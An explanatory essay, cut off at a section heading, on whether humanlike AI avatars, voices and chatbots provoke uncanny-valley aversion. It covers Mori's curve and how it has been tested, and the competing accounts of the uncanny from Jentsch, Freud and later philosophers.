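# The Uncanny and the Uncanny Valley: Whether Humanlike AI Provokes a Distinct Aversion, and Whether Design Should Heed It

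## What the uncanny, the uncanny valley and humanlike AI mean

The uncanny is the uneasy feeling that people get from something both familiar and wrong, such as a waxwork that looks about to breathe. The uncanny valley is a later and narrower idea from robotics. According to this idea, people like machines more as they become more humanlike, until the resemblance is nearly complete and the liking turns into revulsion. Writers now apply both terms to AI systems with human faces and voices.

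On 9 November the Seattle company Nuance Labs unveiled Emma, a realistic moving image of a young woman that holds spoken conversations in real time. Its face is that of Courtney Goffney, a 29-year-old actress who licensed her likeness to the company (Skinner, *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*). By the start of December people were sharing a clip in which Emma, asked to say the letter A a hundred times, makes garbled sounds like screams and laughter (International Business Times UK, *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter*, 2026). In *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway*, Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026) describes showing the clip to her son, who within twenty seconds told her to turn it off. She disliked Emma even in normal use, with its smile, its tilted head and eyes that she found soulless.

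People have also objected to Emma on other grounds. *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* (Hill, 2026) reports a backlash against the company for building a product in the image, expressions and mannerisms of a Black woman. That complaint does not depend on anyone finding the avatar eerie. Goffney told Skinner that she finds the clips of people talking to Emma "very hilarious". Eeriness is a viewer's reaction, so two people can watch the same face and respond differently.

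Human likeness is how closely a thing resembles a person in looks, movement, voice or conversation. Affinity is the warmth or ease a person feels towards the thing. Eeriness is the cold, unnerved feeling that Courquet-Lesaulnier's son had. Mori (2012), *The Uncanny Valley*, is the authorised English translation of the essay that started the subject. In it, the roboticist Masahiro Mori draws a graph of affinity against human likeness, with a sharp dip just before the fully human end.

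Eeriness is different from a lack of affinity. An industrial robot arm inspires hardly any affinity, as Mori noted, but people don't find it eerie. Karl MacDorman, who translated Mori's essay, adds that enemies may feel no warmth for each other without finding each other eerie. MacDorman (2019), in *La Vallée de l’Étrange de Mori Masahiro*, therefore advises readers to treat affinity as a technical term that combines warmth and the absence of eeriness. If a study asks people only how much they like a robot, a low score could mean either that the robot is creepy or that it is merely dull.

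### Two ideas with one English name

Mori was an engineering professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology when he wrote the essay in 1970 for *Energy*, a magazine published by Esso's Japanese subsidiary. No robot of the time looked human. In *An Uncanny Mind*, an interview with the journalist Norri Kageki (2012), Mori traced the idea to wax figures, which he had found creepy since childhood, and to the electronic prosthetic hands then in development, which gave him the same feeling. Asked how readers had responded to the essay, Mori said, "You could say that there was no response."

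Mori's Japanese title was "Bukimi no tani". *Tani* means valley. *Bukimi* combines *bu* (bad) and *kimi* (feeling), and can mean spooky, ominous or disconcerting. In *No Place for Robots*, Robertson (2020) thinks "valley of eerie feeling" is closer to what Mori meant than "uncanny valley".

The phrase "uncanny valley" appeared in 1978 in *Robots: Fact, Fiction, and Prediction*, by the British art critic and curator Jasia Reichardt. Reichardt did not speak Japanese. According to MacDorman (2019), in *Masahiro Mori und das unheimliche Tal*, Reichardt worked from a summary sent by the graphic designer Kohei Sugiura. MacDorman credits her with choosing "uncanny" for *bukimi*, though she later could not recall who had first translated Mori's essay. MacDorman thinks "eerie" would have been clearer and more accurate, but kept "uncanny" in a hasty 2005 translation and the authorised 2012 one because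 the name was already established.

The word "uncanny" was troublesome because Sigmund Freud had already written about it in a 1919 essay on *das Unheimliche* (literally "unhomely", according to a translator's note in Freud's *The Uncanny*). Freud traced the feeling to the return of something once familiar. He was answering Ernst Jentsch, a German psychiatrist who in 1906 had attributed it to uncertainty, above all about whether a thing is alive. Jentsch's essay reached English readers only with Jentsch (1995), seventeen years after Reichardt's book, so most of them in 1978 would have associated the word with Freud.

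Mori was not building on this tradition, although the phrase "uncanny valley" suggests it and Jentsch too wrote about the unpleasant impression that wax figures make. Robertson observes that Mori's essay mentions neither author, nor psychology at all. In 2013 Hirochika Inoue, a former student, telephoned Mori to ask about the connection, and learned that Mori had never heard of it and did not know Freud's essay. MacDorman points to an older parallel in Japan, though Mori came to his idea independently of it as well. The playwright Chikamatsu Monzaemon, who died in 1724, told of a court lady who could rarely see her lover and had a wooden figure made of him, exact down to the number of teeth and lacking only a soul. Seen up close, it frightened her, her love faded too, and she threw the figure away.

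Because the shared name is a coincidence, an experiment that finds a dip in affinity for near-human faces does not support Freud's theory, nor does Freud's reading of ghost stories support Mori's curve. The two men may still have described the same feeling, and some of the mechanisms that psychologists have since proposed look much like Jentsch's. The two ideas now influence each other. *Feeling Uncanny*, the opening chapter of a philosophical book on Martin Heidegger, begins by remarking that humanoid robots have replaced ghosts as the usual example of the uncanny.

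*Shinwakan*, the word Mori coined for the vertical axis of the graph, was also hard to translate. Reichardt rendered it as "familiarity", but familiarity cannot be negative, and the curve drops below zero at the bottom of the valley. Mori himself later proposed "affinity".

The English phrase "uncanny valley" spread slowly. Holbo (2018), in *The History of the Uncanny Valley?*, reread about a dozen of the first reviews of *The Polar Express*, a 2004 film that turned recorded human performances into computer animation and that people now routinely cite as a case of the valley. Several critics complained of dead eyes or said that the film gave them the creeps, but none used the phrase. One of Holbo's readers did find a blog review from December 2004 that called the valley "now-famous", so animators and enthusiasts had the term before newspaper critics did. In Japan, MacDorman found when he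 arrived at Osaka University in 1997 that robotics professors already treated the valley as a reason not to build humanlike robots at all. Yet Robertson's search of Japanese scholarship from 1970 to 2000 found only four articles on it, two of them Mori's, so apparently hardly anyone had studied the rule that people were repeating. That changed after a workshop in Tsukuba in 2005, and by 2020 Robertson counted about 11,000 articles.

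### Assistants, companions and the ways to be humanlike

Mori was thinking of hands, puppets and robots, which are physical, but most AI systems that people meet today have no body. People use an assistant mainly to get tasks done or questions answered, and a companion mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. The same software can be either, depending on how it is used. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who began using AI in 2023 to count the calories in her dogs' food and write occasional poems. She found Anthropic's chatbot Claude personable. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she said. By November 2025, she and a customised version of Claude, which she called Theodore, had exchanged declarations of love.

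Vera's case matters for the uncanny because her customised chatbot, Theodore, resembles a person in some respects and not at all in others. It has a written description, with a strong jaw and brown eyes, but no body. Its human likeness lies in its conversation and the feelings it professes. Nuance Labs' Emma has a face and also replies with humanlike timing. The company's *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) compares when Emma starts a reply with when a real person had replied, over 1,785 questions from the company's own recordings of conversations. The two timings overlapped 89 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for the next closest system. Movement can also strengthen or spoil the likeness. Mori describes a robot with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, built to smile like a person, whose smile turned creepy at half speed.

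A voice alone can unsettle someone. Mark Hachman, a journalist at *PCWorld*, talked to Maya, a voice-only system from the company Sesame, and its hesitations and the way it lowered its voice reminded him of an ex-girlfriend. He was "so freaked out", as TechSpot quotes him, that he ended the conversation.

These cases are hard to place on Mori's graph, which has a single horizontal axis for human likeness. A text chatbot may converse almost like a human but have no human appearance. Its position on the axis could be an average of its features, each feature could have its own valley, or the unease could come from differences in how humanlike the features are. Mori's essay does not settle this, and whether findings about robot faces apply to chatbots depends on the answer.

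### How researchers measure the feeling

In most studies, participants rate pictures or videos that range from plainly mechanical to fully human. They rate how human each item looks and score it on several other scales, which typically have five or seven steps between two opposed words, such as "reassuring" and "eerie". Researchers average the scores for each item and plot affinity against human likeness. If affinity never fell as human likeness increased, the relation would be monotonic. A valley requires three levels of human likeness, x₁ < x₂ < x₃, such that affinity at x₂ is lower than at both x₁ and x₃, with x₂ close to the human end. Scattered data nearly always contain such a dip by chance, so researchers fit a smooth curve and test whether the dip is larger than chance would produce.

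In 2016 Mathur and Reichling published experiments with 80 photographs of real robot faces. They collected the pictures through internet searches under fixed rules, so that they could not pick faces to suit the theory. But the faces differed in many ways, including lighting, expression and ugliness, any of which could lower a rating. The researchers therefore added a second, controlled series of six faces.

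Morphing is the usual way to get that kind of control. Software takes two pictures, say a robot's face and a woman's, and marks matching points on both, such as the corners of the eyes. For each step of the series it moves the points to a weighted average of their two positions and mixes the colours in the same proportion:

blend = (1 − w) × robot + w × human

The picture shows the robot when w is 0, the woman when w is 1, and an even mixture of the two when w is 0.5. Every picture in the series has the same pose and lighting, and only w changes. Yamada and colleagues used the same technique to turn a picture of a cartoon dog into one of a real dog.

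The weakness of morphing is that the middle pictures show things nobody has built. If the software aligns the faces badly, the blend may have a doubled eyelid or a smeared hairline, and people may recoil from that flaw rather than from the near-human face. People also may not see a morph with w at 0.7 as 70 per cent human, so careful studies collect ratings of human likeness even for morphs.

Ratings also capture only what people are willing to report when asked, so some researchers observe behaviour. Mathur and Reichling had participants play an investment game and measured trust by how much each person staked on a robot's honesty. In a 2009 experiment, researchers showed five monkeys a photograph of a monkey's face, a crude computer-made face and a realistic computer-made one. The monkeys looked least at the realistic one, which may show aversion or only a preference for the other two.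 Hachman's exit from the conversation with Maya is a plain case of avoidance. But measuring avoidance alone can miss discomfort, since Courquet-Lesaulnier complains that people find the avatar Emma creepy and keep talking to it. Recordings of brain activity do not solve this problem either. Mori told Kageki that the brain waves presumably look that way because people feel eerie, which does not explain why they feel it.

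### Three open questions

The aversion is real if affinity reliably dips near full human likeness even when the examples are well made. MacDorman estimates that about two thirds of published studies support the valley, a respectable share that still leaves plenty of room for doubt. He also warns against using the idea circularly. Since about 2005, journalists have blamed the valley for any flaw in realistic animation, which he compares to explaining morphine's effect by its power to induce sleep. Saying that Emma unsettles people because it sits in the uncanny valley explains nothing unless there are grounds other than their unease for placing it there.

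It is harder to tell whether eeriness is separate from fear of harm. Mori thought eeriness was part of the instinct for self-preservation and guarded against nearby dangers, such as corpses. People have other reasons to fear AI, and these mix with the eeriness. Courquet-Lesaulnier, for example, objects to Emma's eyes, and her subtitle asks whether people actually want Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. If the two feelings are the same, eeriness ratings measure perceived threat, and good evidence that a machine is safe should dispel the unease. If they are distinct, a perfectly safe machine could still be eerie.

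Views differ on what designers should do about the uncanny valley. In 1970 Mori advised them to aim for only a moderate human likeness, and Mori still gave that advice at 85. Nuance Labs, by contrast, wants AI that "feels human". Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately* calls for the law to intervene, arguing that robots should look and sound like robots. Humanlike design may also make people less cautious. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports that humanlike voices made assistants more enjoyable, and that this enjoyment lowered both the security risk people perceived and their intention to stop using the product. If that holds beyond voice assistants, designers who remove the eeriness may also remove some useful wariness.

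## How Jentsch and Freud explain the uncanny

Jentsch attributed the uncanny to uncertainty, and Freud to the return of something familiar. If Jentsch is right, most of the unease people feel about a talking machine should go away once they know what is speaking, but on Freud's account they could still feel it.

### Jentsch: a doubt at the edge of attention

Jentsch (1906), in *On the Psychology of the Uncanny*, declined to define the uncanny because people differ in what they find uncanny, and the same person may find something uncanny at one time and not at another. He asked instead what mental conditions produce the feeling. His general answer was a lack of orientation. People take familiar things for granted, but they have to fit new things in with the ideas they already hold, and the brain resists that work. Until they have done it they feel uncertain, and the uncertainty can feel slightly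 uncanny. Jentsch thought even a sunrise could seem uncanny to someone who remembers that the earth is moving and the sun is not.

Jentsch singled out one uncertainty as stronger and more general than the rest, the doubt about whether something that seems alive really is, or whether a lifeless object might be alive. Later summaries tend to omit his condition that this doubt feels uncanny when a person is only dimly aware of it. Someone who asks outright whether a figure is a dummy will go and look, and the mood then gives way to another feeling. Jentsch therefore advised storytellers to leave readers unsure whether a character is a person or an automaton, but to keep the question away from the centre of their attention so that they do not stop to settle it.

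Jentsch imagines someone who has never seen a locomotive and meets one at night. It moves for no visible reason and makes regular noises like breathing, so the newcomer takes it for a huge living thing. People are used to small toys and to dolls that open and close their eyes, so these have no such effect, but life-size figures that dance or blow trumpets make many people uneasy. Jentsch adds that the effect grows stronger as the mechanism becomes finer and the copy more faithful.

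Unlike Mori's curve, that rule has no point at which the effect reverses. Jentsch's own premise does imply one, because a copy that everyone took for a person would not cause the doubt he held responsible for the uncanny, at least until people learned it was a copy. He did not draw this conclusion and, given the automata of 1906, had no reason to.

Wax figures were harder for Jentsch to explain. In half-light a visitor may well mistake one for a person, which fits his account. But some people still find the figure unpleasant after they have decided that it is wax. Jentsch suggested that their half-conscious doubts may return each time they notice another lifelike detail, or that they may be remembering their first unpleasant impression. He also knew of people who disliked masked balls and could never get used to the masks, though they knew the masks were harmless.

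Jentsch's appeal to half-conscious doubts saves his theory but makes it hard to refute with people's own reports. If a visitor says "I know it's wax" and still shudders, Jentsch can always reply that a doubt remains underneath. His other explanation, the memory of a first shock, is easier to check because it implies that people who knew from the start what they were looking at should feel much less unease.

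Jentsch was more convincing about who loses the feeling. Nurses stop being troubled by sights that disturb visitors, people who work with corpses lose most of their horror of them, and conjuring experts generally lack the slight nervousness that audiences feel. He attributed this partly to habit and partly to what he called associative working through, in which a person connects the strange thing to familiar ideas until it fits with them. A carter does something similar for a shying horse by letting it see and smell whatever frightened it.

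Jentsch held that an explanation can calm a person without being true, because superstitious people also feel they have mastered much of what they imagine and have certainties like anyone else. On this view, an engineer who knows how a talking machine's voice works would feel calm, and so would a user who is convinced, rightly or wrongly, that a friendly mind lives in the phone. People who have not made up their minds would feel uneasy.

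Jentsch also makes a point close to Freud's. He says people tend to assume, by naive analogy with themselves, that other things are alive. Children talk in earnest to a chair or a spoon, and hit things to punish them. Adults may then be frightened by the life they have half-consciously put into an object.

### What the dictionary gave Freud

Freud called Jentsch's paper "fertile but not exhaustive". He first objected that unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the uncanny, since many new things frighten nobody, and something must be added to the new to make it uncanny. To find out what, he collected cases and looked up the word. He reported that both methods led to the same conclusion, that the uncanny is the kind of frightening thing that leads back to something long known and once very familiar.

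The German word *heimlich* (homely), the apparent opposite of *unheimlich* (uncanny), has two sets of meanings in Daniel Sanders's dictionary of 1860. One describes what belongs to the house and is therefore tame, intimate and comfortable. The other describes what people conceal, such as a secret love affair or a meeting behind someone's back. The Grimms' dictionary shows how the first sense leads to the second. What belongs to the home is hidden from strangers and therefore secret, and because a secret may be dangerous, *heimlich* eventually comes to mean the same as *unheimlich*. Sanders quotes a passage in which one speaker calls a family *heimlich*, like a dried-up pond where one always feels that the water might come back. The other replies that his own people would call that *unheimlich*.

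Freud also took a remark from Sanders, in which the philosopher Schelling says that *unheimlich* is the name for whatever ought to have stayed secret and hidden but has come to light. Freud now had his hypothesis that the uncanny is something from home that a person has hidden away and that has come back.

Freud's dictionary entries are weak evidence about a feeling because they show how German speakers stretched the meaning of a word. Freud admitted that he learned nothing new from foreign dictionaries and that many languages seem to have no word for this shade of fear. The Japanese word Mori used, *bukimi*, does not contain the word for home. Jentsch began his essay by warning against assuming that language is a particularly acute psychologist. The dictionary may have led Freud to a good guess, but his argument has to rest on the cases.

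### The Sand-Man and the doll

Freud's main example is E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sand-Man", a story that Jentsch had pointed to without naming. A nurse tells the boy Nathaniel about a wicked man who throws sand into the eyes of children who will not go to bed, so that their eyes jump out bleeding. Nathaniel decides that this man is Coppelius, a repulsive lawyer who visits his father at night. Coppelius catches him hiding in the study and threatens to drop red-hot coals into his eyes. A year later an explosion kills Nathaniel's father. As a student, Nathaniel buys a pocket telescope from an optician called Coppola. He looks through it into a professor's house and falls in love with the professor's daughter Olympia, who is beautiful, silent and oddly still. She is an automaton, and Coppola made her eyes. Nathaniel finds Coppola and the professor fighting over her and goes mad. He recovers and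 is about to marry Clara when he looks through the telescope again from the top of a tower. He tries to throw Clara off, sees Coppelius in the crowd below, and jumps.

On Jentsch's account, the uncanny effect of Hoffmann's story comes from the doll Olympia, but Freud attributed it to the Sand-Man, who steals eyes. He pointed out that Hoffmann treats the doll with a touch of satire and brings back the Sand-Man at every critical moment. Freud also argued that uncertainty cannot have produced the effect. At the beginning, the reader cannot tell whether the Sand-Man is real or a frightened boy's fantasy. By the end, the reader knows that Coppola is Coppelius and therefore the Sand-Man, yet Freud found the story as uncanny as ever.

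Freud's argument would be a good one if the story ended in certainty. In *Freud on the Uncanny*, the philosopher Mark Windsor (2020) agrees with the many critics who think Freud concluded this too quickly, because the link between the optician, the lawyer and the monster may still be a product of Nathaniel's disturbed mind. Even if Freud read the ending correctly, he showed only that one part of one story is uncanny without uncertainty. He conceded that readers are uncertain about Olympia, the character who resembles a robot.

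Freud attributed the uncanny to fear of castration rather than to uncertainty. Dreams and myths had convinced him that fear of harm to the eyes often stands in for a boy's fear that his father will castrate him, and he noted that the Sand-Man appears whenever Nathaniel is close to happiness in love. Few people outside psychoanalytic circles now accept this reading. Windsor calls it notorious among literary scholars and thinks it applies too widely. Freud also used the return of something repressed to explain dreams, jokes, slips of the tongue and neurotic symptoms, so it doesn't explain what is special about the uncanny. He also treated umbrellas and hats as symbols of the penis, yet people don't find hats uncanny. Even Donovan Miyasaki, a philosopher who wants to keep a version of repression, refers to a "reasonable consensus" that psychoanalytic method does not meet scientific standards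 of verification (Miyasaki, in *The Dissolution of the Ego in Freud's Resolution of the Uncanny*).

The castration reading has drawn attention away from a much better observation Freud made about Olympia. He looked for a childhood fear behind her too and could not find one. Small children, he wrote, do not distinguish sharply between living and lifeless things, and they treat their dolls as people. One of his patients told him that at eight she had still been sure her dolls would come to life if she looked at them in a certain, very concentrated way, and this did not frighten her. Freud wrote that children may even want this to happen, so the source of the uncanny here would have to be a childhood wish, or merely a childhood belief. He noticed that this seemed to contradict his account of the Sand-Man and left it as a "complication" that might prove useful later.

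If a living doll delights a child but unsettles an adult, the adult's idea of what dolls can do has changed. Freud described a similar reversal in the idea of the double, a figure who looks exactly like oneself. Following Otto Rank, he supposed that people first invented doubles, including the immortal soul, as insurance against death. Once people outgrew that stage of thought, the friendly double became a messenger of death.

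### Repressed complexes and surmounted beliefs

Most of Freud's remaining examples involve neither eyes nor dolls. On a hot afternoon in a provincial Italian town, he walked by accident into a street of prostitutes, hurried away, and found himself back there twice more, with a feeling he could only call uncanny. Someone who keeps coming across the number 62 in a single day, on a cloakroom ticket, a cabin door and a train compartment, will be tempted to read a meaning into it, perhaps the age at which he will die. When a patient of Freud's learned that an old gentleman had taken his usual room at a spa, he said he hoped the man would have a stroke, and two weeks later the man did.

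Freud connected these cases through what he called animistic thinking, in which spirits inhabit the world and a wish can act on it directly. He believed that every individual passes through such a phase, as he thought humanity had, and keeps traces of it. He separated this from castration and similar material only near the end of the essay, where he concluded that the uncanny has two sources. It arises when an impression revives a repressed childhood complex, such as the fear of castration or a fantasy of being in the womb. It also arises when something seems to confirm a surmounted belief, meaning one that a person has given up but not wholly lost.

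A suggestive image is enough to revive a repressed complex, whether or not the event is real, so Freud thought that this kind of uncanny works as well in a novel as in life. A surmounted belief, by contrast, returns when something seems to confirm it. Educated adults no longer think that wishes kill, but they are not quite sure of their newer view. When the old gentleman has his stroke, the patient is briefly like someone concluding that wishes can kill after all. Freud called this purely a matter of testing reality, and added that most uncanny experiences in real life are of this kind.

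Some machines could fall under the other heading. Freud put severed hands and dancing feet with the castration complex, above all when they move by themselves, and he would presumably have filed there the electronic prosthetic hands that gave Mori the creeps. A machine that talks resembles nothing on that list. It fits the surmounted beliefs, where Freud also placed the coming to life of lifeless objects and where Windsor puts dolls, automata and waxworks. In this case the sequence would run like this:

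1. As a child, a person talks to dolls and spoons as if someone were there.
2. The adult gives this up, without ever being fully rid of it.
3. A machine answers in a human voice, apparently with interest.
4. For a moment the old belief seems right, the adult's judgement objects, and the person feels the conflict as uncanny.

It follows that some people should never feel the uncanny. Freud said that anyone who had completely got rid of animistic beliefs would be immune, whatever coincidences or strange noises he met. Miyasaki adds a second group, the obsessional patients Freud described, who expect their presentiments to come true and are never surprised when they do, though one of them, the patient whose wish preceded the stroke, did call the experience uncanny. The two groups suggest that the feeling should be weakest in people who are certain that a machine has no mind and in people who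 are certain that it has one, and strongest in people who are unsure. Jentsch's view implies nearly the same pattern for different reasons, so a survey that found this pattern could not show which of them was right.

An incident from Freud's own life shows how close the two accounts can be. Oxford University Press' *Explaining Freud's concept of the uncanny* (2019) retells it from Carl Jung's autobiography. In 1909, while the two men were talking, Jung felt as if his diaphragm were turning into red-hot iron, and a loud bang came from the bookcase beside them. Jung called it a "catalytic exteriorization phenomenon", which Freud dismissed as bosh. Jung predicted a second bang, and when it came, Freud stared at him aghast. Jung, who believed in such phenomena, took the bang as confirmation, while Freud, who had surmounted the belief, was shaken. But Freud kept listening, heard the bookcase make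 the same noise many times with no connection to his thoughts, and wrote to Jung that his readiness to believe had vanished. This outcome also fits Jentsch's account, because the feeling disappeared once the doubt was resolved.

### What Freud conceded

Freud acknowledged that for almost every example that supported his theory, one could find a similar one that contradicted it. A severed hand is uncanny in a fairy tale by Wilhelm Hauff, but not in Herodotus, where a thief leaves his dead brother's hand in the grip of a princess who is trying to hold on to him. An instantly granted wish horrifies the guest in the story of Polycrates' ring, but nobody finds it uncanny in "The Three Wishes" when a woman wishes for a sausage and her annoyed husband wishes it onto her nose. Snow White opening her eyes in her coffin is not uncanny either, and Hans Christian Andersen's living tin soldiers and kitchen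 utensils charm readers.

The living household object matters most here, because a talking kitchen speaker roughly imitates one. Freud noticed that nearly all the counterexamples came from fiction. He thought the uncanny requires a conflict of judgement about whether something incredible might be possible after all. A fairy tale openly adopts a world in which spoons talk, and readers accept its rules, so the conflict never arises. The same goes for the ghosts in *Hamlet* and the souls in Dante, which are gloomy or terrible but not uncanny.

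When a writer claims to describe the ordinary world and then steps outside it, readers respond as they would in real life. By the time they see through the trick, it has worked, but it leaves some resentment. Freud admitted to "a kind of grudge against the attempted deceit" after reading Arthur Schnitzler's story *Die Weissagung* (The Prophecy) and others that flirt with the supernatural. A writer can soften this resentment by never making clear which sort of world the story is set in.

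This grudge differs from the uncanny feeling. It comes afterwards, is directed at a person, and would make sense even if the trick had been pleasant. Freud supports the distinction only with his own reaction to a few stories, but it applies easily to machines. A cartoon animal that chats inside a children's game is like the fairy tale. A telephone voice that lets the listener take it for a human being is like Schnitzler's story, and a listener who finds out may feel resentful or spooked, either one without the other.

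Whether an event feels uncanny also depends on point of view. Readers of Herodotus enjoy the thief's cunning and do not share the princess's fright, although Freud supposed that she probably fainted. In a farce by Johann Nestroy, a man who thinks he is a murderer opens one trapdoor after another and sees what he takes to be his victim's ghost rising from each. The audience laughs because it knows he is mistaken. By the same reasoning, people who share clips of the avatar Emma going wrong are in a position like the audience's, so their reports may differ from those of the person who was speaking to it at the time.

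Freud raised two doubts about his own account that he left largely unanswered. He asked whether the uncanny feeling that silence, darkness and solitude give people shows that danger plays a part. In the essay's last lines he replied that these belong to a childhood anxiety that most people never quite lose, and he referred the reader to another work. He also asked whether he was justified in leaving out intellectual uncertainty altogether, having admitted that it mattered in people's attitude to death. He did not return to this question directly. But the conflict of judgement that he used to explain fairy tales is a form of uncertainty, and Windsor concludes that Freud's better theory needs the uncertainty he had rejected along with Jentsch's account.

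That concession narrows the dispute without ending it. Jentsch's uncertainty is about whether a particular object is alive, while Freud's is about whether things of that kind can be alive at all. Someone who talks to Emma knows that it is software, which answers Jentsch's question. The same person may still be unsure, after a well-timed reply late at night, whether software can have a mind, and reminding them that Emma is software would not help much.

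### People who never believed in ghosts

Windsor's main objection to Freud's theory of surmounted beliefs, in *What is the Uncanny?* (2019), concerns people who never held such beliefs. Suppose someone who has never believed in ghosts sees something like a ghost float down the corridor one night. On Freud's account, this person should not find it uncanny, because they have no old belief for it to confirm. Windsor thinks this is plainly wrong.

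Freud wrote that "we—or our primitive forefathers" once held these beliefs, so he could reply that a person may inherit a belief he never personally held. But this assumes that each individual's development repeats that of the species, and perhaps that acquired characteristics are inherited, and biologists have largely abandoned both ideas. Freud's anthropology is doubtful as well. Windsor recalls Wittgenstein's remark that the man who stabs a picture of his enemy still builds his hut out of real wood, which suggests that a magical practice is poor evidence of a mistaken belief about how the world works.

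The evidence about childhood is mixed. Jean Piaget, the developmental psychologist, thought that children see lifeless objects as alive and cannot properly separate reality from make-believe. Later experiments found that children as young as three can reliably sort ghosts and witches from cups and scissors. Yet when experimenters asked four- and six-year-olds to imagine a creature in a box and then left them alone with it, many admitted wondering whether something was inside. In another study, many four-year-olds said that tulips can feel happiness and pain. Similar thinking appears in adults. Paul Rozin and his colleagues found that educated Westerners dislike throwing darts at a picture of someone they love and are reluctant to put on a serial killer's jumper.

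These results fit better with a lasting readiness to entertain such ideas, whatever a person professes to believe, than with a childhood belief that adults later drop. Windsor proposes revising Freud along these lines. The revision answers his own objection, because someone who has never believed in ghosts may still be ready to consider the possibility of one late at night.

His other paper takes a different course and drops the history altogether. There he defines the uncanny as "an anxious uncertainty about what is real caused by an apparent ...". In full, a person experiences something as uncanny if and only if four conditions hold:

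1. The person experiences it as a concrete object or event.
2. The experience clashes with what the person believes is possible.
3. The clash makes the person uncertain about the thing.
4. The uncertainty makes the person direct anxiety at the thing.

The second and third conditions matter most. Ordinarily, a person who thinks there is no milk in the fridge and then sees a bottle changes his mind. People revise their beliefs about what is possible less readily, and they cannot will away an experience that seems to contradict those beliefs, so the conflict remains. A waxwork looks alive although the viewer knows it is wax, so it seems both animate and inanimate. Windsor adopts Jentsch's idea of half-conscious doubt here and suggests that the viewer's knowledge may be unable to change the impression of life. He thinks identical twins are uncanny for a related reason, because they look like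 one person in two places.

The fourth condition distinguishes uncanny events from magic tricks. A good magician also baffles an audience with an apparent impossibility, yet people pay to see it and applaud. Windsor argues that the magician plays with the audience's grasp of reality, whereas an uncanny event seriously threatens it. This is plausible, but it comes close to defining uncanny impossibilities as the ones that make people anxious. The definition is more useful for ruling things out. An ugly or clumsy robot that nobody experiences as impossible may repel people without being uncanny in Windsor's sense, however they rate it on a questionnaire.

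A text chatbot can meet the first condition, since each reply is an event that the user sees. Whether it meets the second depends on the user. If he believes that software cannot care about anyone, a reply that strikes him as caring conflicts with that belief. If he thinks that machines may come to have feelings, or already have them, he sees nothing impossible in the reply and should not find it uncanny. Under Windsor's definition, the feeling can therefore fade as people change their minds about what machines can be, even if they never get used to a particular machine.

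Miyasaki objects that "apparent impossibility" is too detached a phrase. A person who only notes that something impossible seems to be happening will look for an explanation, perhaps in fear, but the uncanny requires a moment of conviction. For an instant one has to feel that the spirits are real, before taking the thought back with "For a minute, I almost thought . . ." On his view, people are unsettled to discover that some part of them believes something they otherwise do not. He explains this through repression, which brings back the difficulties of psychoanalysis, but his description of the experience does not depend on that explanation. Mark Hachman may have broken off his conversation with the voice system Maya at least partly because his own response to it unsettled him.

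In a later article, *Experiences of the uncanny reveal cracks in our metaphysics*, Windsor suggests that the thought that a perfect copy of a human being is not human would be enough to make it uncanny. Jentsch could not easily say this, because a person who has that thought is no longer in doubt about what the thing is. Windsor thinks very lifelike figures are uncanny because they threaten people's sense of what it means to be human. If he is right, better engineering would not remove the feeling as long as people knew the figure was not human.

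## Mori's uncanny valley and the tests of its curve

Jentsch and Freud tried to explain why some things feel uncanny. Masahiro Mori was more interested in which things do, and he drew a graph to show it. Psychologists have tested his curve in a way that they have never tested Freud's essay, because it is easy to ask people to rate a robot but hard to measure a surmounted belief. Only parts of the curve have held up.

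### Along the graph

Mori compares the designer of humanlike robots to a hiker, who has to cross hills and valleys on the way to a summit and so sometimes loses height. He thought that people's affinity for robots likewise sometimes falls as the robots come to look more human.

The industrial robot is near the start of the curve. It has an arm that stretches and turns but no face or legs, and people feel hardly anything for it. The toy robot is halfway up the first rise. It is still a sturdy mechanical figure, but it has a face, a torso, two arms and two legs, and Mori noticed that children seem deeply attached to such toys.

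The curve then drops, and near the bottom Mori puts a realistic prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints, though it is a little too pink. At a glance it passes for real. Someone who shakes it feels a cold, limp grip, realises the hand is artificial, and recoils. Mori gives this reaction a negative value, so the hand ranks below the industrial robot although it looks far more human.

The curve rises again through the puppets of *bunraku*, a traditional Japanese theatre in which three puppeteers dressed in black operate a puppet about a metre tall. A healthy person is at the top of the second, higher peak.

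Mori admits that up close the puppet looks less like a human being than the prosthetic hand does, yet he places it nearer the human end of the curve. His reason is that a theatre audience sits at a distance, ignores the puppet's size, follows its hands and eyes, and becomes absorbed in the play. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, point out that Mori uses "human likeness" to mean both an object's physical properties and how people perceive it. Anyone who tests the curve has to choose between the two.

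The graph most readers know is also partly MacDorman's work. In *No Place for Robots*, Robertson compares it with the Japanese original. Mori's first graph shows only the toy robot and the puppet, on axes without fixed intervals. MacDorman's redrawing adds the industrial robot, the prosthetic hand and the healthy person. It also leaves out a point from Mori's second graph, the "physically disabled person", whom Mori placed on the slope leading out of the valley.

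That second graph deals with movement, which Mori says is fundamental to animals. He expected it to strengthen whatever people already feel, making the hills higher and the valley deeper. A switched-off industrial robot is only a greasy machine, but people begin to warm to it when its gripper moves with the speed and acceleration of a human hand. The prosthetic hand becomes more unsettling when it moves. Mori describes a model from Vienna that detects the faint current in the wearer's arm muscles and drives the fingers with a small motor, and he is sure that a woman who shook it in the dark would shriek. He also imagines a craftsman in his workshop at night who sees his mannequins start to move. In both cases an object that already looked alive gives a further sign of life that the person knows is false.

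Mori puts the corpse at the bottom of the valley in his curve for still things, and a healthy person on the second peak of his curve for moving things. The zombie, a corpse that moves, lies at the bottom of the deeper valley in the moving curve. At death the body stops moving, cools and turns pale, but its shape stays almost entirely human, so Mori draws an arrow from the healthy person straight down to the corpse. He thought this fall explained the valley, which he linked to the instinct for self-preservation.

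### Why Mori told designers to stop early

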